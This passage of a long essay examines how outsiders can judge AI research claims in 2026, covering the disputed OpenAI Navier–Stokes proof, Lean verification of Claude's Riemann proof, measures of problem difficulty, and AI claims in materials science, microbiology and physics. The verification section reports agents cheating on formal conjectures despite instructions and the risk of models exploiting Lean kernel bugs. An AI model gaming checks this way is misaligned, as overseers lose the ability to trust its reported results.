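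OpenAI denies taking anything from the pair. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It also says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. Bubeck said that staff had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt the model. But the company conceded that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" might have helped to improve its models, which it thought unlikely but could not rule out. No independent account of the private calls has emerged, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.

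Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the machine had some help from people. Staff chose the problem after hearing that others had succeeded with AI, which gave them a reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. A rumour that a problem has been solved doesn't provide any of the mathematics, but if this one also included the method, as Buckmaster suspects, OpenAI's model had a much better start.

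OpenAI's prompts and training records might show whether its model drew on Buckmaster's drafts, but an expert in fluids could not settle the question by comparing the two sides' proofs. On 8 September nobody could even make the comparison, because OpenAI had not yet published its proof, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had published theirs with Lean code. A resemblance would prove little. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but also that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had invented it. The method, called forcing, adds an outside force to the fluid. A model could have learned it from the inventors' papers without any access to Buckmaster's drafts. Differences between the proofs wouldn't rule out training on the drafts either,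 since a model can learn from a draft without copying it.

On the morning of the announcement, Buckmaster wrote that the far bigger story was "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do", Scientific American reported. He had good reason to belittle OpenAI's model that week, so his opinion of its ability is more credible than a friend's would be.

Alpöge is the only source for how he and Claude divided the work on the Riemann proof. He says that he chose the line of attack and that Claude outpaced him near the end. Torres cites a report in Quanta that contrasts this repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge has motives to credit both Claude, as an Anthropic employee, and himself, as a mathematician, so it is hard to say whether his account is biased or in which direction.

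### How 17 million lines passed in a day

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published 175,187 files of Lean code but no paper. A version in ordinary prose came to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, as Yates notes, and they might never have finished checking one this long. The Lean community finished in a day because computers did nearly all of the work and everyone knew what to test. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in order.

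No program can decide whether a formal statement means what it should. On Xena, Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the statement and the error would come to light. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone had stated the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros whose real part is greater than 1, Lean would accept an easy proof, because mathematicians have long known that no such zeros exist.

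The real hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, ζ, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In Mathlib's version, every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, provided that s is not a negative even number and is not 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes these conditions one at a time to show what each is for. The negative even numbers are known zeros whose real part is not 1/2, so the statement would be false without the first condition.

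David Loeffler's first version of the statement left out the condition that s is not 1, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction assigns one, about −0.977. If this arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. It isn't 0, so the omission didn't matter, but recognizing the risk took knowledge of the subject.

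This work was finished long before November 2026. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) published the formal statement sixteen months before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit one. Alpöge's files also prove a generalized version, which covers relatives of ζ called Dirichlet L-functions. The formal statement of that version came with the release and had received less scrutiny. In total, a person had to read about twenty lines.

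Checking whether the code compiles means running all the files and seeing whether Lean reports an error. This mostly requires a powerful computer. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people reported that the Riemann proof compiled. Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his progress through the day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), and all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 Universal Time.

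**Does the code prove the paper's main result?** Lean code can compile and still prove less than the paper does. Buzzard found that, of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

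To rule this out for the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom, Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the proof and found only Lean's three standard ones.

**Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean?** Few people would have worried much about this in 2025, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. But agents do cheat in other ways. The Next Web mentions a Google DeepMind test on 71 formal conjectures in which 14% of the agents cheated after being told not to.

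The remedy was to use several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, in the hope that they wouldn't share a mistake. Joachim Breitner had recently produced a stronger kernel, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains the limits of that guarantee. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also still spoil the result, so Breitner had con-leche translated into another language, Rust, to make a second kernel, con-ron, which is very unlikely to suffer from the same fault.

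In Sutherland's checks, three kernels besides Lean's own had accepted the proof by 10 p.m. on 20 November, one of them, con-leche, in just over three minutes. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron returned no verdict because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof. The communities' statement the next day reported that con-leche and con-ron had both accepted it.

Claude, the model that found the proof, also helped to check it. It wrote con-leche and con-leche's consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code. This would be a serious objection if the verdict depended on con-leche or Sutherland alone, but other people wrote the other kernels, and Sutherland published his logs, the exported proof and instructions for repeating the test. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, also with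 Claude Code, and posted the scripts. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports the same result. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted that as well.

None of these checks explained why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, but its 265-page second draft still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof ought to give people understanding, and that this one gives none. They have a point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, such as a mathematician whose theorem assumes it, can now rely on it.

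### Where an eminent judge still helps

Of the three questions, correctness now depends least on eminent experts, at least when a proof is written in Lean and its statement is short. Well-known number theorists were among the people who certified the Riemann proof, but their reputations weren't needed, because anyone with the hardware could run the same programs and get the same answer. Eminent mathematicians had contributed earlier, by settling the wording of the statement.

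Longer statements still need much expert reading. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Proofs without Lean code also need readers. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error. But AI models now do some of this reading. In the same week as Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

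An expert's eminence helps surprisingly little in judging how much the machine contributed. Buckmaster, a professor in the relevant field, spoke to OpenAI's staff directly and still got no answer about the training data. A Fields medallist reading the finished proof would know less than he did about the machine's contribution. An outsider needs access to the prompts, the failed runs and the training records, and a company can refuse that to anybody.

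That leaves novelty as the question that most needs an expert's judgement. AI can do part of this work too, as GPT-5 did when it found the papers that Bloom had missed. But Astra's paper on the ten results still presented Miller's argument as its own, and people who knew the field had to explain which earlier ideas mattered and how much they had contributed. Those people are not always the most famous. On sofic groups, a journalist would have learned more from Thom, who had co-written one of the two papers the proof drew on, than from a better-known mathematician in another field.

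## How hard the problem was, and what solving it shows

A specialist can trace every idea in a proof to an earlier paper and still not know how hard it was to combine them. People outside the field mostly care how hard a problem was because they want to infer how capable the machine that solved it is. The nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof tried to make this inference, and they differed on how hard the problem had been.

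### How the construction works

Erdős's own construction starts from a square grid. Each grid point is a pair of whole numbers, so the square of the distance between two points is a sum of two squares, such as 1² + 2² = 5. A point well inside the grid has 8 others at distance √5, 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. The count doubles each time because 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each extra prime gives more ways to write the number as a sum of two squares. But the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow faster and faster to fit the longer distance. Shrinking the grid then turns the chosen distance into one unit, and the number of pairs one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

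Number theorists write the grid point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, the Gaussian integers, belong to a large family of number systems, so it is natural to try replacing them with a richer system. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Will Sawin explains that this idea looked unpromising because picking one system and letting the region of points grow, as Erdős did, only gives Erdős's bound again. OpenAI's model instead kept the region and the primes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complex systems. Number theorists already knew from work by Golod and Shafarevich that suitable sequences exist, but nobody had used one on this problem.

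Suppose that a system of complexity f gives at most Aᶠ points and at least Cᶠ pairs, where A and C do not depend on f and C is larger than A. Then n points have at least n^(log C / log A) pairs. The change matters because this exponent stays above 1 however large n becomes. If A were 100 and C were 107, the exponent would be about 1.015. In the nine mathematicians' simplified proof, it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Sawin's refinement then raised the excess to 0.014.

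### Why nobody had found it

Noga Alon judged the problem's difficulty by the people who had failed to solve it. He believed that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, along with many mathematicians outside the field, and he called the solution an outstanding achievement. So much failed effort is good evidence that a problem is hard, provided the effort went in the right direction.

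Thomas Bloom suspected that most of it hadn't. Erdős offered $500 for an answer either way, but he always believed his conjecture, so most people probably tried to prove it. In Bloom's view, the construction needed a good mathematician who would:

1. spend a lot of time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture;
3. think it worth the trouble to extend Erdős's grid to other number systems;
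4. know enough class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to see that existing theorems would finish the job.

If one able mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. A problem could therefore stay unsolved for eighty years even if no single step was beyond a good researcher. The model met the first condition because OpenAI gave it the problem, and its training had covered the relevant theory. It could also spend time on ideas that a person would dismiss, which Bloom thought was typical of AI's most surprising results.

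The experience of Jacob Tsimerman, a leading number theorist, suggests that the coincidence was only part of the difficulty. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity, without finding one. He also had the main idea, which was to let the complexity increase, but found the prospect "very scary" because there were so many ways to set up the construction and it was hard to keep any intuition about them.

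Melanie Matchett Wood was more confident in people. She believed that a team with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample a month earlier if it had been asked to look for one and had spent as long on it as the authors spent on the model's proof. She may be right, but her hypothetical team starts with the time, the goal and the expertise, three of Bloom's four conditions. She agreed that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a team.

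Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself, not just as a leading indicator. The Olympiad medals of 2025 were leading indicators, because nobody needed the answers and mathematicians were interested in what later models might do. A result that is exciting in itself would interest them even if a person had found it. Timothy Gowers agreed, writing that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

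But a result can be exciting without being very hard to get. Litt compared the proof to the solutions of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known problems that were solved with fairly short, clever arguments. He suspected that more such problems exist and noted that AI finds them by going through whole lists of problems. On this reading, the unit distance proof is important mathematics, and much of what it shows about AI is that it can now be applied to problems that few people had time for.

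### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers tried to define difficulty using an idea his group at Cambridge has been discussing, which it calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Gowers's version is roughly the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct a proof.

He measures the hint in bits, so a hint of k bits picks out one of 2ᵏ possibilities. An expert without the hint could always try every possibility, so Gowers adjusts the measure to

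2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof with the right hint.

Suppose t is 50. If the expert needs a 10-bit hint, the difficulty is 1,024 + 50 = 1,074. If she needs a 20-bit hint, it is 1,048,576 + 50 = 1,048,626, nearly a thousand times as much. Doubling t to 100 would add only 50 to either figure. So by this measure, a two-page proof that depends on an idea nobody would think of trying can be much harder than a long proof in which every step is obvious.

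The formula understates the work involved in a brute-force search. If the expert had to work for 50 units on every hint before giving up on it, the totals would be 51,200 and about 52 million. Gowers acknowledges that his formula leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints, and says that one can adjust for it.

Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. In a book of standard hints this might take one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers counts it as more than one bit, because he had worked on the problem a little and had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. A common measure of surprise in bits is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the expert had given to what she learns. An expert who had given the conjecture a 1 in 32 chance of being false would get five bits from the hint.

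Gowers thought that after one more general hint, an expert would naturally replace the Gaussian integers with another number system. Sawin added the hint that these systems should increase in complexity while the primes stay small. Gowers guessed that the whole sequence of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Guth and Katz's proof on a sister problem of Erdős's, a proof that combined several surprising ideas. He admitted that he was "speculating wildly", and he didn't estimate the number of hints for either proof. Someone could measure how many are needed by giving them one at a time to experts who hadn't seen the solution, but all nine authors had seen it.

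The measure helps explain how a machine could solve a famous problem without much insight. If each of the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem had tried a different hint, they would have tried every 10-bit hint in one round and every 20-bit hint in 105 rounds. With a thousand times as much computing power, they could search hints about ten bits longer in the same time. A company could therefore solve harder problems by spending more on computing, even if its model had become no better at telling which ideas were promising. An outsider who sees only the finished proof can't tell whether the company used more computing power or its model got better at choosing ideas.

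### Are counterexamples easier for machines?

Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, which he would have taken as a sign of much greater ability. Many people have since discounted AI results in a similar way. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* sorts these results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

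There was some evidence for the discount by August 2026. Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all of the most famous problems solved by AI had been solved by finding counterexamples. The four he had in mind were the unit distance conjecture, the existence of a non-sofic group, a problem about colouring networks, and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Levent Alpöge and Claude had refuted in July.

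However, Gowers doubted that machines have any special talent for counterexamples. He pointed out that people use the word "counterexample" for an object that refutes something they had good reason to believe. Few experts had firmly believed that every group is sofic, so he would call the new group an example. He had also weakly expected the answer that OpenAI's model found to the colouring problem. And mathematicians have to find objects with special properties in almost any proof, whatever the final theorem looks like.

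Gowers's own explanation was that models know a great deal and can keep trying after many failed attempts, which suits some ways of searching for examples. Other searches require a mathematician to sense early whether an approach is making progress, and he thought that models still lacked this "nose". When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it would often report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reports without any real progress.

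In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tested the discount on the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results on these problems, compared with about a quarter of human results from the past decade. If AI were mainly good at counterexamples, its share should have been well above the human one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also found that about a fifth of OpenAI's October results (78 of 372) were counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap a good deal, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

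The pattern Gowers saw in August was real. If a quarter of major results are counterexamples, the chance of getting four in a row is about one in 256. But he had picked the four for their fame, and he doubted that two of them were counterexamples. The chance of two in a row is one in 16, which isn't remarkable. The models had also improved by December, and their most famous result by then was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which meant showing that something holds in every case.

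The counts have weaknesses too. They depend on what the person counting calls a counterexample, and they don't measure how hard the results were. AI might still have solved its hardest problems by counterexample and its easier ones by proof. But listeners no longer have a good reason to discount an AI result just because it is a counterexample. The length of the hint is a better guide, and a short hint can lead to either kind of result.

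### Hindsight

Bloom was astonished to hear that AI had settled the unit distance problem. He was a little less surprised when he learned that the answer was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it was a natural extension of Erdős's grid. Gowers noticed that experts reacted the same way to several later results. They were amazed at first, then looked closely and decided that a suitable person could have found the argument with a small hint.

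One explanation is that the hints really were small. Another is that any solution looks easy once somebody has explained it. The reaction would be the same in either case, so it is not evidence for either explanation. Tsimerman, who had tried the problem and failed, warned that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Gowers, who was also aware of the temptation, bet in the companion paper that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

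The best protection against misjudging a problem's difficulty is a judgement recorded before it was solved. Erdős had raised his prize for the unit distance problem from $300 to $500, and Bloom had listed it among the top ten Erdős problems a month before the model solved it. The record is even clearer for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that earlier results left open whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That doubt was much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis because people had been naming it as the warning sign for three decades.

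Experts who say that a solved problem was easier than its reputation may also be right, because of how companies choose what to announce. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October results came from about 4,000 problems, of which the model solved about 9%. The solved problems will tend to be the ones that were easiest for the model, even if experts had rated all 4,000 equally hard. The unit distance result came from a similar process, in which OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind Epoch AI's test on 68 such problems, calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

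Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results like the unit distance proof an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to research. Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), based on his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, explains how much this leaves open. Tao restates the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, can do some tasks in some fields with some rate of success. Two people who argue about whether AI "can do mathematics" may just be filling in each "some" differently.

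The unit distance proof shows what the task and field were and, if OpenAI's account is right, how much supervision the AI had. It doesn't show the expense or the success rate. For those, Tao cited the second round of First Proof, which tested four publicly available systems on ten new research problems under controlled conditions. Expert referees accepted at least one solution for seven of the ten problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. These problems were much less famous than Erdős's, but a success rate can be calculated because the number attempted is known.

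Gowers also said in advance that he would be confident models had overcome their remaining weakness if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen in a certain high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The 2016 proof used a method unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians rushed to learn it and apply it elsewhere. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* notes that Gowers's test has no deadline, and complains that other coverage had portrayed him as a sceptic.

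Some of the October results come close to passing Gowers's test. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of them "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. The two results solve very different problems with a trick Sauer had used in his own work, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Because the trick was already in the literature, they would probably not pass. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof passes, because mathematicians must understand its method before they can find it surprising.

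### Whether a solution has to be understood

Before objecting to the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that OpenAI's model had not really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that people can grasp, explain to each other and use to make further progress. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. A machine can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and they call this an answer rather than a solution.

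They don't dismiss formal proof, but they think a genuine proof has to be both logical and intelligible. They recall that William Thurston, one of the great geometers of the last century, announced a major theorem with proofs that critics found incomplete, and that these critics thought doing so could block progress in the area. They can also cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says that a proof in the Navier–Stokes problem gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

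In their later article on the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede add a reason about trust. A proof lets a mathematician believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because she can in principle go through the argument herself. Nobody can go through 17 million lines of Lean. A mathematician can rerun the check, but she then relies on software and the people who wrote it, which puts her closer to the position of a newspaper reader.

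Their view has some historical support. Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and Galois soon showed the same thing with a deeper explanation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

Tao, who published *After Math* on his blog, had drawn a similar distinction in August between generating proofs and digesting them. In the five stages he describes, somebody finds a proof, checks it, and writes it up clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and eventually it reaches the textbooks in its best form. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the rest, so Tao expects more and more correct proofs that nobody has digested. He thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being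 first and more for explaining. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on their result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if it has been verified in Lean.

He also noticed that AI's prose makes difficulty harder to judge. In a paper by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often marks where the author struggled, but a polished AI paper may present the hard step in the same even tone as the routine ones.

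The reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that understanding is separate from capability. A system that can settle the Riemann hypothesis has that ability whether or not anybody learns from the proof. Tao himself calls the question of what mathematicians value "orthogonal" to the question of what AI can do. Yates was writing about what AI can do when he said it had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of mental endeavours, while De Toffoli and Duede were writing mostly about what mathematicians value. They may well be right about what mathematicians should want, but a minister who reads that AI "didn't really solve" the problem and concludes that the system is weaker than reported has misunderstood them.

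Understanding bears on capability in one respect, because AI systems can be good or bad at explaining proofs. In August, Tao called AI's record on this "decidedly mixed". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State had used Claude to draft a 73-page account of the Riemann proof, which lists the steps still taken on trust. The company Axiom had extended the method to other number systems within ten days, assuming three published theorems. So people were already using AI models to build on the proof while Kevin Buzzard could still say that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

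In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the new ideas in the October papers to have practical uses once mathematicians understand them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. If they do, experts will find it harder to say how difficult the next problem was. Gowers could estimate the hints for the unit distance proof only because he and his colleagues had analyzed the argument, working from an 18-page proof.

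## Sciences in which no proof can settle the claim

The mathematicians who judged the unit distance proof had everything they needed in 18 pages. A chemist who reads that an AI system has discovered a new material can't judge the claim from reading alone, because the evidence is a powder in another laboratory. She may need months to make and measure the powder herself, and even then she and the discoverers may disagree about whether it is new. Theoretical physicists can have the same difficulty. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, says that a theory has to be checked against nature, because it can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. Her remark appears in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times report.

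Companies and newspapers publicize AI results without waiting for experiments to test them. In the best-documented cases from materials science, biology and physics, the first interpretation of the result later needed correcting. Two of these interpretations overstated what the AI had achieved, and one understated it.

### Crystals that may not be new

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 should be stable. At the same time, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley published results from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and analyzes what comes out. The group reported 43 novel materials, by its critics' count.

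"Stable" here is a calculated result. Suppose a compound ABC₂ could split into AC and BC. If the calculated energy of ABC₂ is lower than that of AC and BC combined, splitting would require energy, so ABC₂ counts as stable against that split. GNoME's builders compared each candidate with the compounds it might turn into. This is a sensible way to narrow down a huge number of candidates, but it doesn't show how to make the crystal or what it would be good for. Google DeepMind could point to 736 predicted structures that other laboratories had made. Those support the calculation, although the laboratories had made them without GNoME's help.

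Outside chemists wanted more than this before calling it a discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) define a new compound as one with either a new composition within a known type of structure or a completely new structure, and they note that only some new compounds lead to useful materials. They welcomed the approach but found little evidence of predictions that were novel, credible and useful. One researcher told 404 Media that many predictions were clearly nonsensical, and that most high-school students could see this for H₂O₁₁. That formula has eleven oxygen atoms for every two hydrogen atoms, while water has one. A few absurd formulas show that the filter let some bad candidates through, but they don't establish an error rate for the other 2.2 million.

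The case against A-Lab was more detailed. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 products and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Much of their argument concerns how to identify a powder. A chemist shines X-rays on it, records the pattern of peaks, and adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A-Lab used software for the fitting, and the critics judged that software unreliable.

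Leeman and colleagues also objected that the predictions ignored disorder. A predicted crystal might have two metals alternating in a regular arrangement. In a real powder, the two metals often share the same positions at random, and this disordered version may be a substance chemists have known for decades. The two versions can give very similar X-ray patterns. A-Lab's team could therefore count a powder as new because it seemed to match a predicted structure, but Leeman and colleagues wanted to rule out every known substance that would explain the pattern equally well before they accepted it as new.

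Ceder's reply, as VentureBeat reported it, included new evidence that A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients. That doesn't answer the objection about disorder, because the already known substance can contain the same ingredients. He also conceded that a human could do "a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray data, and said the paper's aim was to "demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a fair defence of the robot, since running experiments unattended is an achievement even if the products are already known, but the claim in the headlines was about new materials.

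The critics responded quickly by the standards of chemistry. They posted the first version of *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024) on 8 January, about six weeks after the announcements, and PRX Energy published the final version in March. Yet a reader who saw the news in November and didn't follow the subject afterward would still believe the claim about the 43 materials. All four researchers who spoke to 404 Media thought AI could help people find new materials, and objected only to calling these two papers breakthroughs.

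Chemists have since raised similar complaints about newer systems. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026), by a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, reports that Microsoft's MatterGen model "predicted" a compound that was already in its training data. This complaint is much easier to check than the A-Lab dispute because nobody has to make anything. The mistake resembles the one over the ten Erdős problems, whose answers were also already in print. Ceder has conceded some of the criticism of the quality of A-Lab's analysis, but his critics go much further and conclude that there was no new material. An outsider should probably treat A-Lab's 43 claimed materials as unproven, and GNoME's list as suggestions for chemists to test.

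### A match with unpublished work

In early 2025 Google asked José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, to try its "AI co-scientist". Google DeepMind (2026) describes the system as a group of AI agents, built with Gemini models, that repeatedly generate, debate and improve hypotheses. Penadés gave it a question whose answer his team had already found but not yet published.

The question was how certain pieces of DNA, which can help bacteria resist antibiotics, get into many different species. A virus that infects bacteria uses its tail to attach to a cell and inject its DNA, and each kind of tail fits only some species. Penadés's team had found that the pieces of DNA can take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. After two days, the co-scientist's first choice was the same explanation.

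Penadés was so shocked that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. TechSpot reported that he told the BBC his results were nowhere online for the system to find. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes him as saying that the test amounted to having the algorithm propose "the very same hypothesis that we arrived at" through years of work. The press then presented this as a race, for example in Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

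Comparing the co-scientist's speed with the ten years Penadés's team took is unfair, because the team both thought of the explanation and tested it in the laboratory, whereas the co-scientist only proposed it. Without the team's experiments, nobody would have known that the system's first choice was right.

A more serious problem came out within weeks. New Scientist reported that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses to spread, and that the system had received this paper as part of the test. At the time of the paper, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. So the co-scientist had been given most of the explanation and supplied one more step. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in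 separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

Suppose Penadés at first thought that a system that merely combines published findings had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching his answer, and that a system with scientific originality had a 1 in 2 chance. The match would then favour originality by 50 to 1. If the 2023 paper raises the combining system's chance to 1 in 4, the match favours originality by only 2 to 1. The answer is still correct, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine is original.

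Penadés knew the subject better than almost anyone and was among the few people who could recognise the answer, but his own experience was a poor guide to how hard the last step was. A belief about viruses in the same cell had held his team back. New Scientist suggested that the system may have missed this supposed limit. If so, the step that took the researchers years was a short one for the system. In Gowers's terms, the test included a long hint, and Penadés did not at first notice how long it was.

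He was still right to find the system useful. He said its four other suggestions all made sense, and that his team had started work on one they had never considered. If experiments support that suggestion, it will be better evidence than the match, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

The correction did not reach as many people as the headline. On 17 March 2025, a reader quoted the New Scientist report in a comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025). Google DeepMind announced the publication of the co-scientist research in Nature on 19 May 2026, more than a year after most people had formed their impression.

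Testing an AI on questions with unpublished answers is still a good idea. The organisers of the long-running protein-structure assessment use many proteins at a time, so that one lucky match has little effect on the result. In 2026 a group of physicists tried the same approach with fifty problems.

### Fifty calculations and their answer keys

In the spring of 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, asked an AI model for a result he had worked out but never published. The model got it wrong, but it did well enough that he and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind decided to build a proper test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected fifty such problems from specialists. Each had to be relevant to current research and have an answer that nobody could look up or easily guess. A leading expert working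 without AI would typically need about a day to solve one, and a physicist in a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

One problem concerns a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves the five-dimensional version, so the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and write a program to solve them. This took Raju a day even though he had co-written the paper. Two of the weaker AI systems found the right formulas but did not adapt them, an error that an expert would have noticed at once.

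OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with one prompt each and no hints, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the other three systems solved between 21 and 34. Astra still solved 46 without internet access, which suggests that it had memorized large parts of the literature. The one problem that no system solved gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Kagan-Kans (2026) calls it something of a trick question in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

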